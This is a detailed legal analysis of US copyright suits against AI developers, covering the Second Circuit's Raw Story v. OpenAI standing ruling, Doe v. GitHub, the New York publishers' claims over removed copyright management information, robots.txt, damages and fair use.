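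Judges Richard Wesley, Dennis Jacobs and Eunice Lee heard argument on 18 March 2026. (Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing the music publishers' case in California, is a different person.) Mealey's *2nd Circuit Hears Media Companies' Attempt To Revive AI Copyright Suit* (2026) summarises the dispute as whether downloading articles and removing their CMI is a sufficient injury.

*2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that one judge asked whether OpenAI's system had copied the articles while removing the CMI, and expressed surprise when the company's lawyer could not explain. The majority decided the appeal on that question.

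### The majority relied on an old injury

Wesley wrote for the majority on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, he held that the outlets had standing because they had plausibly alleged that removing the CMI itself involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. Raw Story (2026) reports the same reasoning and adds that the alleged copying took place through text extraction, and that the court treated unauthorised reproduction as a traditionally recognised copyright injury.

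In the water investigation example, the crawler makes one copy when it saves the page. The extraction program makes a second copy when it writes the article to a new file without the reporter's name.

The historical analogy is therefore ordinary copyright infringement. Authors have been able to sue over unauthorised copying since the first federal copyright statute of 1790, so the injury is long established in American law. Unlike defamation, which requires that someone else read the statement, copyright infringement does not require the owner to show that anyone saw the copy. Unauthorised reproduction is complete once the copy exists, even if it never leaves the company.

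The outlets had also made a broader argument, that stripping CMI is an injury on its own. The court left that question "for another day", Faisal reports, and so did not adopt Rakoff's view that the loss of CMI is itself close enough to a traditional copyright harm. The difference would matter to a publisher that licensed its archive to an AI developer on the condition that the bylines stay in place. If the developer had permission for every copy it made and broke only the promise about bylines, the publisher might have no unauthorised copy to point to and would need the argument the court left undecided.

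The majority's reasoning also makes it hard for a developer to contest both standing and removal. If the developer argues that its program left the saved page alone and only wrote a new file, it has described another copy, which is the injury that gives the publisher standing. The developer could more easily contest standing if its program had deleted the byline from the saved page and made no second copy, but it would then have more or less admitted the removal.

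### The dissent asks what the missing byline changed

According to Faisal, Jacobs objected that the outlets would have suffered the same alleged harm even if the CMI had stayed attached. If OpenAI had one extraction program that kept bylines and another that dropped them, each would make one new copy of the water investigation, and the publisher would be no better off with the first. Yet only the second could violate Section 1202(b). On this view, the outlets sued over the removal of CMI but described an injury caused by copying.

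This objection is serious because *TransUnion* requires the defendant's violation of the statute to cause the plaintiff's harm, not just occur at the same time. McMahon had made a related point when she said the outlets' real complaint was about unpaid use.

*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) supports the majority's position. People living near planned nuclear plants challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. Their injuries included the warming of nearby lakes, which had nothing to do with their legal argument about the cap. The Supreme Court let them sue because the plants would probably not have been built without the cap. An injury can therefore differ in kind from the legal wrong, so long as the wrong led to the injury.

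Whether removing the byline led to the second copy in *Raw Story* depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. If it would not have run the extraction program, the second copy would not exist, and the majority is right. If it would have run a more careful program that kept the byline, the copy would exist anyway, and Jacobs is right. The second alternative seems more realistic, since a company building a training set was going to copy the text somehow. But it depends on a fact about OpenAI's software that the company's lawyer could not supply in March, and at this stage judges have to read the complaint in the plaintiffs' favour.

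Either way, the ruling lets the owner of an unregistered work base a CMI claim on an infringement it cannot yet sue for, because copying the work without permission is still an injury.

### How the two rulings compare

| | Ninth Circuit, *Doe v. GitHub* | Second Circuit, *Raw Story v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Injury that gave standing | A substantial risk that Copilot will reproduce the programmers' code without its notices | Unauthorised copies of the articles, allegedly made while removing the CMI |
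| Theory before the court | Output theory | Input theory |
| Ruling on whether the alleged conduct violates Section 1202(b) | It does not | None |
| Ruling on whether stripping CMI for training violates Section 1202(b) | None, because the programmers forfeited the argument | None, because the appeal was only about standing |

The different injuries also support different remedies. The programmers' risk of future harm could not, on its own, support damages. The news outlets can seek damages because they rely on copies that OpenAI has allegedly already made. They may have more trouble getting an injunction, since a past copy does not prove that there will be another. Raw Story can point out that it publishes between 40 and 60 original articles a day, but it would still have to show that OpenAI is likely to run the new ones through the same process.

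### Is there a circuit split?

There is no circuit split yet. A circuit split occurs when two courts of appeals answer the same legal question differently. Such splits are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case, so parties who have lost an appeal have an incentive to find one.

One judge could follow both rulings in the same case without contradiction. Suppose the newspaper that published the water investigation sues over both the extraction program that dropped the byline and the chatbot that later repeated four paragraphs without it. The judge could let the newspaper sue over the extraction, as the Second Circuit did, but dismiss the part of the claim about the chatbot's answer, as the Ninth Circuit did, because nobody removed a byline from that answer.

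The rulings are largely compatible. The Ninth Circuit requires a plaintiff to allege that someone removed CMI from a copy of an existing work, and the news outlets allege this.

Both courts found standing but for different reasons, which makes it the more likely point of conflict, though neither court rejected the other's reason. The Ninth Circuit did not say that a private copy can never injure anyone, and the accounts of the Second Circuit's decision do not suggest that it said a risk of future output is never enough. McMahon had found that risk too small for Raw Story, while the Ninth Circuit found it large enough for the programmers. These findings differ because the programmers had near-verbatim examples of their own code and the outlets had no comparable examples of their articles.

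It is unclear whether the Second Circuit discussed *Doe v. GitHub*. Neither Faisal's nor Raw Story's report on the decision mentions it. The majority had no particular need to discuss it, since it was not deciding what "remove or alter" means. In January, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *2d Ciruit oral argument in Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2026) described the two appeals as raising separate issues: standing in New York and identical copies in California.

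A real split could still develop. The Second Circuit might hold that a chatbot's answer without a byline is a removal. Or the Ninth Circuit, if it hears an input claim, might adopt Jacobs's reasoning and hold that copies made during extraction do not count as an injury from the loss of CMI. The companies had challenged standing at the training stage in *Doe v. GitHub*, but the court did not have to decide the point. Until it rules on that, California plaintiffs can cite *Raw Story* as persuasive precedent.

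It would help some plaintiffs more than others. People who publish under open licences have allowed everyone to copy their work, so they cannot simply call an extracted copy unauthorised. They would have to argue that permission depended on keeping the notice. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, applied Ninth Circuit law and held that copying software in breach of such a condition can infringe copyright. The argument works only if the condition covers private copies, which depends on the licence. Where it does, these plaintiffs have a good answer to Jacobs, because the copying would have been lawful with the notice left on, so the missing notice caused the injury.

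### What happens next in the trial court

The Second Circuit vacated the dismissal and sent the case back "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint", as Raw Story quotes the order. The trial court must therefore accept a new complaint, which will presumably describe the text extraction in more detail. The case should go to Stein, who took it over from McMahon. OpenAI has until 18 December 2026 to ask the Second Circuit for a rehearing and until 4 March 2027 to petition the Supreme Court, unless it gets more time or a rehearing request resets the second deadline.

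Once the outlets file the new complaint, OpenAI can ask Stein to dismiss it on other grounds. McMahon dismissed the suit for lack of standing, so no judge has decided whether these outlets have properly alleged the intent and knowledge that Section 1202(b) requires. Stein has let similar removal claims by some other publishers proceed, which should help the outlets.

Proving the CMI claims will be harder. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* describes a photographer's suit against a stock-image company in which the Second Circuit upheld summary judgment against the CMI claims. The photographer had no evidence that the company had the required knowledge or intent. Even with standing, Raw Story and AlterNet will need such evidence about OpenAI.

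The outlets also return to a litigation that has advanced in their absence. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). A ruling for OpenAI could damage the outlets' claim before they have gathered much evidence. If Stein held that the copying was fair use and also followed Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*, there would have been no infringement for the missing bylines to conceal.

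If the suit survives that, the outlets will have to prove their standing. The complaint's description of text extraction was enough for the appeal, but at summary judgment they will need OpenAI's records or its engineers' testimony to show that the software copied their articles.

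## What does the ruling mean for news publishers suing in New York?

*Doe v. GitHub* threatens only a small part of the news publishers' litigation in New York. Most of the claims over copyright management information (CMI) that have survived there concern training data, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, has the claim most at risk. The company accuses OpenAI of distributing whole articles without their CMI, partly through ChatGPT's answers.

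### One judge for all the cases

The Second Circuit revived Raw Story and AlterNet's suit on 4 December, as Patton reported, and the two publishers are rejoining a much larger group of plaintiffs before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The suits are combined in a multidistrict litigation, in which a panel of judges sends similar cases from several federal courts to one judge, who handles everything up to trial. This one combined suits from New York and California, with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervising the exchange of evidence, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025) says the transfer gave Stein's view of the law "tremendous significance".

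Stein's court is in the Second Circuit, so *Doe v. GitHub* does not bind him, though he can follow it if he finds it persuasive. Ziff Davis originally sued in Delaware, and its case would normally return there for trial. The ruling would not bind that court either, because Delaware is outside the Ninth Circuit.

Stein cited Judge Tigar's January 2024 California ruling in the GitHub case in both of his main opinions on the publishers' claims, once on what counts as a copy and once on a state-law claim for unjust enrichment.

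### The claims one by one

Three rulings determine which CMI claims these publishers kept. Rakoff (2025) ruled on The Intercept's claims in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* before the case went to Stein. In April 2025, Stein ruled on three suits in the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). The plaintiffs are The New York Times; the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which publishes *Mother Jones*; and the Daily News group, eight newspapers that include the *New York Daily News* and the *Chicago Tribune*. In December 2025, Stein (2025) ruled on Ziff Davis's claims, which are against OpenAI alone, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

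| Publisher | Claim | Against OpenAI | Against Microsoft | Position after December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | (b)(1), removal during training | Failed, may replead | Failed, may replead | No live claim known |
| The New York Times | (b)(3), distribution through chatbot answers | Failed, may replead | Failed, may replead | No live claim known |
| Daily News group | (b)(1), removal during training | Survived | Failed, may replead | Live against OpenAI |
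| Daily News group | (b)(3), distribution through chatbot answers | Failed, may replead | Failed, may replead | No live claim known |
| CIR | (b)(1), removal during training | Survived | Failed, may replead | Live against OpenAI |
| CIR | (b)(3), sharing stripped articles between the two companies | Failed, may replead | Failed, may replead | No live claim known |
| The Intercept | (b)(1), removal during training | Survived | Failed with prejudice | Live against OpenAI |
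| The Intercept | (b)(3), sharing stripped articles between the two companies | Failed with prejudice | Failed with prejudice | Over, unless an appeal revives it |
| Ziff Davis | (b)(1), removal during training | Survived | Not sued | Live against OpenAI |
| Ziff Davis | (b)(3), distribution through ChatGPT answers and a published dataset | Survived | Not sued | Live against OpenAI |

The position may have changed since then. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's web page about the litigation lists two orders from 2026 that narrowed the plaintiffs' claims. It is unclear whether either order affected a CMI claim, or whether The Times or other plaintiffs repleaded the claims they had lost.

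If The Times has no CMI claim, OpenAI's exposure under Section 1202(b) is far smaller than the number of works in the litigation suggests. Rijo reports that the news plaintiffs together assert 10.8 million works. The Times alone claims to own more than 10 million registered works, so most of the total is probably its own. At the statutory minimum of $2,500 per violation, one violation for each of 10 million articles would come to $25 billion.

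None of the five publishers had a pending CMI claim against Microsoft. They had pointed to its investment in OpenAI, the computers it supplied for training and its Copilot assistant, but none of that involved removing bylines from articles.

### Why the training claims survived

The Times lost its removal claim even though it gave the court more than 100 pages of examples of chatbots repeating its articles. It argued that since the answers had no bylines, OpenAI must have removed the bylines during training. Stein rejected this inference because the answers were excerpts, and the training copies could have kept their bylines even if the excerpts left them out. The Times also alleged that training removes CMI "by design" but did not explain how.

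The Daily News group and CIR did explain how OpenAI allegedly removed copyright information. They alleged that OpenAI built a training set called WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet keeps the main article and leaves out footers and copyright notices. Newspaper, which the music publishers accuse Anthropic of choosing, also misses copyright notices but can capture the author and title. According to CIR, OpenAI chose not to use that feature because it wanted the results to match Dragnet's.

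The alleged motive is tidiness, but Section 1202(b)(1) requires only that the removal be intentional, and someone who leaves the author field switched off has made a choice about authors' names. CIR also alleged that the two programs were publicly known to drop CMI and that OpenAI's data scientists would have known this. Stein found this enough at the pleading stage, where the Second Circuit tells judges to be lenient about allegations of a defendant's state of mind.

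The Intercept tried to support its removal claim with evidence. OpenAI had published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains in WebText, which included 6,484 addresses from The Intercept's site. The Intercept ran both extraction programs on three of its pages and attached the results. Its data scientist also searched a public re-creation of C4, a training set that Google had made from Common Crawl, and found 2,753 Intercept addresses. None of the article copies in that data set had a copyright notice or terms of use, and most lacked both author and title.

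The C4 evidence is the weakest of these because it shows how Google cleaned its data, and The Intercept alleged only that OpenAI had used a similar dataset. But Rakoff did not expect more from a plaintiff when OpenAI kept its recent training datasets secret.

The age of WebText is a bigger problem. It goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and The Intercept could allege only "on information and belief" that OpenAI used the same or similar extraction methods for every later version. OpenAI argued that, at most, it learned of its models' tendency to repeat articles after it had built the early datasets. Rakoff answered that the removal had allegedly continued. At summary judgment, the publishers will need evidence of which programs OpenAI ran on the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Stein has paused the claims about nine newer models, including GPT-5, in the Ziff Davis case, so those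 models' training data will not help for now.

### Whose infringement did the removal assist?

The publishers also have to connect the missing bylines to an infringement. The New York judges made that connection differently from the California judges and from each other.

Rakoff contrasted a reader who removes an article's byline to get a cleaner page with a copywriting service that removes it and passes the article off to clients as its own work. Under the knowledge requirement, only the copywriting service should be liable, because only its conduct creates a serious risk of further infringement. OpenAI may have wanted clean text, like the reader, but it was building a product that supplies text to other people, like the copywriting service.

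The Intercept's first theory was that OpenAI had concealed its own infringement. Judge Rakoff found it hard to see how removing bylines from a private database hides anything. He accepted the second theory, that ChatGPT's users would infringe by reusing articles they received without CMI. OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a way to produce material for an audience, and it had promised to pay the legal costs of commercial customers sued for infringement. The promise is modest evidence at best, since a company might make it to reassure customers about suits it expects to win.

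Stein accepted both theories for the Daily News group and CIR. He relied on *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), in which the Second Circuit held that the infringement can be the defendant's own and can already have happened. In California, by contrast, Judges Chhabria and Lee relied on concealment.

*Doe v. GitHub* does not undermine the New York theory, even though that theory involves ChatGPT's answers. An answer can infringe copyright even if ChatGPT removes nothing when writing it, and OpenAI's earlier removal of the byline from the training file may have made that infringement easier.

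### Why the distribution claims failed in April 2025

The Times and the Daily News group argued that ChatGPT distributes their articles without CMI whenever it repeats them. Stein doubted that a chatbot's answer is a distribution, since courts have required a sale or transfer of ownership, not just a display on a screen. But he assumed it was one and rejected the claims for another reason.

Paragraph (b)(3) applies to "works" and "copies of works", and New York judges have generally allowed claims under it only where the defendant reproduced all or substantially all of the work. The chatbot answers in The Times's complaint fell well short of that. Many came from several successive prompts, with the paragraphs in a different order from the original, and nearly all the examples in its exhibit stopped mid-sentence. Under this test, the chatbot that repeated four paragraphs of the water investigation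 would not have distributed a copy of it.

Stein worried that otherwise anyone who posts a few block quotes without the byline could owe statutory damages. The worry is sensible, but the statute already addresses part of it, because someone who quotes a few paragraphs has seldom removed a byline, and a fair quotation does not infringe. The Ninth Circuit's focus on removal would protect most people who quote, even without a rule about length.

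For their distribution claims, CIR and The Intercept argued instead that OpenAI and Microsoft passed stripped articles to each other. They relied heavily on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data". Rakoff found that Nadella, read in context, was expressing confidence in Microsoft's own abilities, not describing a delivery of news articles, and Stein agreed.

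This theory would fit the Ninth Circuit's rule, because it concerns copies of real articles with the CMI removed. It failed only for lack of facts. If OpenAI's records show that it sent such copies to Microsoft, CIR could ask to plead the claim again. The Intercept could not easily do so, because Rakoff dismissed its claim with prejudice.

### How Ziff Davis kept its distribution claim

Ziff Davis met the completeness test. It attached what it said were whole articles, some from ChatGPT's answers and some from a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published on GitHub. The sample allegedly contained the full body text of hundreds of Ziff Davis articles.

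OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had prompted ChatGPT to produce the articles. Stein replied that if ChatGPT could do this for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly done it for others. OpenAI also argued that an answer is a display and not a distribution. Its terms of use counted against that argument because they purport to transfer ownership of the output to the user. The published sample also came with a licence that let anyone copy, publish and sell the data.

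At the hearing, OpenAI argued that some of the answers carried CMI because they included links to Ziff Davis's pages. The statute's definition of CMI covers links to identifying information, but Stein did not have to decide whether these links were enough, since the articles in the published sample had none. The argument could matter more as chatbots cite their sources.

According to the order, OpenAI contested distribution and completeness. Stein did not discuss whether a model that writes an article from scratch has removed anything from it, the question that decided *Doe v. GitHub* nine months later. So he has not rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading.

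### Ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention

Ziff Davis also sued under another part of the DMCA, Section 1201(a), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a work. Its websites had robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, ignored these files.

Stein dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to the lawn. Unlike a password, robots.txt stops only crawlers whose owners have decided to obey it. Stein also found that even if the file did control access, OpenAI had not circumvented it, because disregarding a request is different from decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

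Ziff Davis then sought to amend its complaint, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on robots.txt, found that compliance hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files. Stein refused the amendment as futile three days after the first ruling, according to Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who describes the decision as the first on this question in AI copyright litigation. Even if OpenAI broke its word as alleged, robots.txt would still be a request to crawlers rather than a barrier to access.

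Publishers in Stein's court who cannot prove that anyone removed their CMI therefore have one fewer alternative. A robots.txt file could still help show that the publisher did not permit the copying.

### How New York's test differs from the Ninth Circuit's

For distribution claims, Judge Stein asked how much of the article the output reproduced. The Ninth Circuit asked whether anyone had removed copyright management information (CMI) from an existing copy. The Times's excerpts fail both tests, but the tests would give different results in some other cases.

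If ChatGPT writes out the whole water investigation from its parameters without the byline, the output could meet the New York test, as Ziff Davis's examples did, but it fails the Ninth Circuit's. If an AI company instead cuts the byline from the article and sends four paragraphs of the stripped file to a business partner, that meets the Ninth Circuit's removal requirement but probably not the New York test.

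In New York, the Times could therefore fix its claim about ChatGPT's output by getting ChatGPT to produce complete articles, but this would make no difference in California.

The New York rule has also lost some support. In April 2025, Stein cited Tigar's GitHub ruling alongside the New York cases on complete copies. The Ninth Circuit has since affirmed Tigar's result without adopting his test. The New York cases don't depend on his ruling, but Stein can no longer say that courts in New York and California agree on what to measure.

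### What would fail if Stein followed the Ninth Circuit?

The four pending removal claims against OpenAI should survive because they involve existing copies. The Daily News group, CIR, The Intercept and Ziff Davis all allege that OpenAI took saved web pages, which are existing copies, and removed the copyright management information (CMI) from them.

OpenAI's best argument for extending the ruling to these claims relies on the publishers' allegation that Dragnet makes "further copies" of only the main article content. OpenAI could argue that the new file never contained the byline, but that argument is no stronger here than in the music publishers' case.

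Ziff Davis's distribution claim would split in two. The part about the published WebText sample should survive, because OpenAI allegedly stripped copyright information from real articles and then gave them to the public. The licence also helps show the required state of mind, since telling strangers that they may copy and sell someone else's articles is an obvious way to enable infringement. The main threat to this part is the time limit. OpenAI argued that the WebText claims came too late, but Stein declined to consider the argument because OpenAI first raised it in its reply brief. OpenAI can raise it again, although in April 2025 Stein rejected a similar argument about the other publishers' claims.

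The part of the claim about ChatGPT's answers would probably fail where the model generated the article from its parameters, unless Judge Stein accepted the combined input and output theory that *Doe v. GitHub* left unsettled. Answers that ChatGPT copies from a live web page would have to be analyzed separately.

Losing the ChatGPT part would not end Ziff Davis's case, but it could reduce the damages. If each delivery of a stripped article counts as a separate violation, there could be far more violations from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than from the published sample.

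### The ruling and the pending motions

Anthropic quickly cited the GitHub ruling in California, as PayAuthors reported. It is not clear whether OpenAI or Microsoft has cited it to Judge Stein, or whether the publishers have responded to it. Both companies were defendants in *Doe v. GitHub*, so they almost certainly know about the ruling. It is more useful to OpenAI, because Microsoft had no CMI claim left to defeat.

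OpenAI would struggle to get Judge Stein to reconsider his December 2025 order based on the Ninth Circuit's decision in Doe v. GitHub alone. A judge in New York normally reconsiders a ruling because of a change in controlling law, and Ninth Circuit decisions aren't binding there. OpenAI could more naturally raise the decision at summary judgment.

It is also unclear whether the pending summary judgment motions on fair use extend to the CMI claims. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft's request covers training on books and news articles. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has supported the companies. Stein had not ruled by early November.

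A fair use ruling for OpenAI that covered only training would damage the New York CMI claims less than the *Kadrey* ruling damaged the book authors' claim. There would be no unlawful training to conceal. But Rakoff relied on infringement by ChatGPT's users, and Stein also accepted that theory, so the publishers could still argue that the missing bylines made it easier for users to infringe. They would need proof that ChatGPT repeats articles from its training data often enough for OpenAI to have expected it.

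Articles that ChatGPT fetches from the web would not fill that gap. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief arguing that training was likely fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, Rijo reports. If Stein agreed, the publishers could have a strong infringement claim over ChatGPT's search answers. That claim would do little for their claims about WebText, because an article that ChatGPT downloads today does not come from a file that OpenAI stripped years ago.

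## How large a hurdle was cleared for AI developers?

*Doe v. GitHub* removed a significant hurdle for AI developers in the Ninth Circuit by sparing them a liability for their models' output that could have grown with every answer. It helped them much less with training, which is the main issue in most of the copyright suits against them.

### Reactions to the ruling

CCIA, the technology trade association that supported the companies, overstated the result when it headed its article of 18 September "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case". CCIA says the court adopted its position, which is true for Copilot's output. But CCIA's brief had also argued that this kind of training is fair use, which the court did not decide. The court also declined to consider what the companies did to the programmers' code before training. CCIA acknowledges later in the article that the decision is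 "not a blanket defense for all AI-generated code".

On the day of the ruling, Mullin, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), called it a "big win" for internet users and programmers. Although the losing plaintiffs were programmers themselves, many people who publish open-source code also use tools like Copilot to write it.

The law firm Fenwick gives the most accurate short description of the ruling in the title of its analysis, *Nothing to Remove: Ninth Circuit Holds Copilot Creates New Code, Not Stripped Copies*. Law360 led instead with the programmers' failure to raise the input theory properly, which matters more to anyone planning the next lawsuit.

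Commentators had read too much into this case before. After Judge Tigar dismissed the claim over copyright management information (CMI) in 2024, the technology news site The Decoder suggested that AI systems might avoid liability as long as they did not make exact copies. But inexact copies could already infringe copyright, and the Ninth Circuit did not adopt Tigar's test.

The programmers described their case more broadly than the court did. According to Courthouse News, their lawyer Jesse Panuccio said at the February hearing that copying the code and stripping its CMI violated the DMCA. He added that the evidence was in a GitHub repository, including code that went into Copilot with its CMI removed. That is largely a complaint about training data, and the court held that the programmers had forfeited it. The companies therefore won partly because of how the programmers ran the appeal,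 a mistake another plaintiff could avoid.

### Who filed briefs

The court received six outside briefs. Four supported the companies, according to the list kept by ChatGPT Is Eating the World: one from CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, both technology industry groups; one from EFF and Public Knowledge; one from Authors Alliance; and one from a group of intellectual property law professors. A fifth, from the app industry trade association ACT, supported neither side.

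Four large organisations signed the only brief supporting the programmers: the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and STM, which represents scientific, technical and medical publishers. Authors' groups were divided, as the Authors Guild wanted stronger protection for credit, while Authors Alliance worried about how that protection would affect people who build on existing works.

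The publishers' groups argued mainly against the identicality requirement, which they said conflicted with the wording and purpose of Section 1202 and with copyright treaties the United States has signed. They also said it left text especially vulnerable because text is so easy to alter. EFF and Public Knowledge defended the requirement as a limit on abusive claims. EFF and Public Knowledge backed the winning side and the publishers' groups the losing one, but the court decided the case on other grounds and did not adopt the requirement.

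### Should developers have to give credit?

EFF (2025) says Congress wrote Section 1202 to help copyright owners identify possible infringements and to encourage licensing. In its view, the programmers were asking for a "freestanding right of attribution", which would burden people who use works lawfully.

American law supports EFF on this point. It gives some visual artists a right to have their names on their work, but most authors have no general right to credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to create one from trademark law, warning of a "mutant copyright law". Chamber of Progress and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) similarly warns of a "dangerous super-copyright".

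The industry groups' examples are less convincing. CCIA (2025) points out that people may remove CMI when they make memes or alter images, and could face legal risk for it. But someone who crops a photographer's name out of a picture has removed CMI from an existing copy, which is what the Ninth Circuit says a plaintiff must allege, so the ruling doesn't protect them. The knowledge requirement does, since few people who make memes have reason to think they are helping anyone to infringe, and fair use perhaps does too.

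A better objection to compulsory credit is that nobody may know whom to credit. Hundreds of programmers have written a short function that sorts dates, and many of their versions look alike. If Copilot writes another, naming one of those programmers would be arbitrary and possibly false. The objection weakens as the match gets longer. Forty distinctive lines, including a misspelt comment, probably have one source, and software can search for it. In 2023 GitHub introduced a feature that compares Copilot's suggestions with public code and links to matching files and their licences, so crediting long exact matches is evidently possible, at least for code the company can search.

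A missing notice can also hurt the person who receives the code, an argument for the programmers' side that gets too little attention. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to publish the source of the whole program. Suppose a company pastes 40 lines from Copilot into its commercial product, and they match code under such a licence. Without a notice, the company may not learn of the licence until the author's lawyer contacts it.

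The treaty argument does not help much here. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 requires countries to provide remedies against people who knowingly "remove or alter" electronic rights information, the same wording on which the programmers' claim failed. The treaty is a reasonable argument against letting someone escape liability by changing one word of an article stripped of its credit, but it does not obviously require a new text to carry a credit.

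Congress could require developers to credit long exact matches, perhaps only when finding the source is practical. A judge interpreting a ban on removing copyright management information has no comparable way to set those limits.

### What the claims could cost

If a developer stripped the CMI from 10,000 articles while preparing training data, and a court counted one violation per article, statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation would total $25 million to $250 million. A publisher that had registered all the articles in time could also sue for infringement, for which ordinary statutory damages are $750 to $30,000 per work.

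| Claim | What the court counts | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI removal | 10,000 violations | $25 million | $250 million |
| CMI removal | One violation for the whole automated run | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Ordinary infringement | 10,000 registered works | $7.5 million | $300 million |
| Wilful infringement | 10,000 registered works | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |

The first two rows differ only in how a judge counts violations. If the developer processed the same articles separately for three models, and the judge counts each time as a separate violation, the minimum rises to $75 million.

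Section 412 of the Copyright Act generally rules out statutory damages for infringement that began before the work was registered, with a three-month grace period after publication. A publisher that registered nothing would have to prove its actual losses from infringement, but it could still seek $25 million or more under Section 1202.

A court might also count fewer works than articles, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed one award per music album instead of one per song. If a judge treated each day's newspaper like an album, and the 10,000 articles came from 100 issues, the ordinary range would shrink to between $75,000 and $3 million. A publisher that releases each article separately online has a good argument that each is a separate work, but the court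 would have to accept it.

A plaintiff also does not always have to choose between the two claims. In 2013 a New York jury awarded the photographer Daniel Morel both kinds of statutory damages over his pictures of the Haiti earthquake.

*Doe v. GitHub* changes none of these totals, because the hypothetical developer stripped the articles before training. The ruling matters for damages based on a service's answers. CCIA observed in 2025 that generative AI services handle hundreds of millions of queries a day. Suppose one service answers 300 million, and one answer in a million repeats somebody's work without its notice. If each such answer were a violation, the service would commit 300 a day. At the minimum of $2,500 per violation, it would owe $750,000 a day, or about $274 million a year. Infringement damages do not increase with each answer, because they are awarded per work.

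The output theory was a serious financial threat, and removing it was worth a good deal to developers. But no AI developer is known to have paid damages on that theory, and a plaintiff would also have had to prove what the developer knew or had reason to know.

### Fair use is still undecided

Fair use could settle far more of the pending litigation, including the CMI claims if other judges follow *Kadrey v. Meta*.

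Developers have done well on one part of the fair use defense. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that Judges Alsup and Chhabria had correctly found the purpose of AI training to be highly transformative. But a transformative purpose is only part of the first of the four fair use factors, and the two judges disagreed about pirated books and market harm. No federal appeals court is known to have decided whether training generative AI is fair use.

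An appeals court has now decided the fair use question for a different kind of AI. On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the GitHub ruling, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup. Ross had used thousands of headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. The trial judge had found Ross's use not transformative because Ross took the headnotes to make a competing tool easier to build.

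The Third Circuit at first kept its reasoning sealed. It treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The judges also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in generative AI cases anyway, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

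Ross's search engine pointed users to existing court opinions, while a chatbot writes new text, so a chatbot's developer has a better claim to have made a new kind of product. But an AI summary of yesterday's council vote competes with the newspaper's article at least as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. The Ross ruling binds the Delaware court where Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI would normally go to trial. If a judge applied its reasoning and found that training infringes copyright, CMI plaintiffs would again have an infringement that the missing notices could have concealed.

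In early September 2026, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the New York litigation, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). In the 20-page document, the department argued that compulsory "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026). It also argued that training is a new and transformative use. Fischer and Flynn report in *Scoop* (2026) that the filing surprised key agencies, so it may not reflect a view the whole government had agreed on.

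Judge Stein does not have to follow it. The argument about transformative use fits the legal test, although it adds little to what OpenAI can argue itself. The argument about national competitiveness fits less well because competitiveness is not one of the four statutory factors, though judges sometimes consider a use's benefit to the public.

### Claims over copied output and pirated books

A plaintiff who can show that a chatbot repeats a protected work can sue over it without relying on Section 1202. Sookman notes in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that Stein's December 2025 ruling let claims of infringement in AI output proceed, along with claims that OpenAI diluted famous trademarks by attaching them to text the trademark owners had not written. A developer can therefore be sued for false credit as well as missing credit, which is one reason not to treat automatic attribution as an easy fix.

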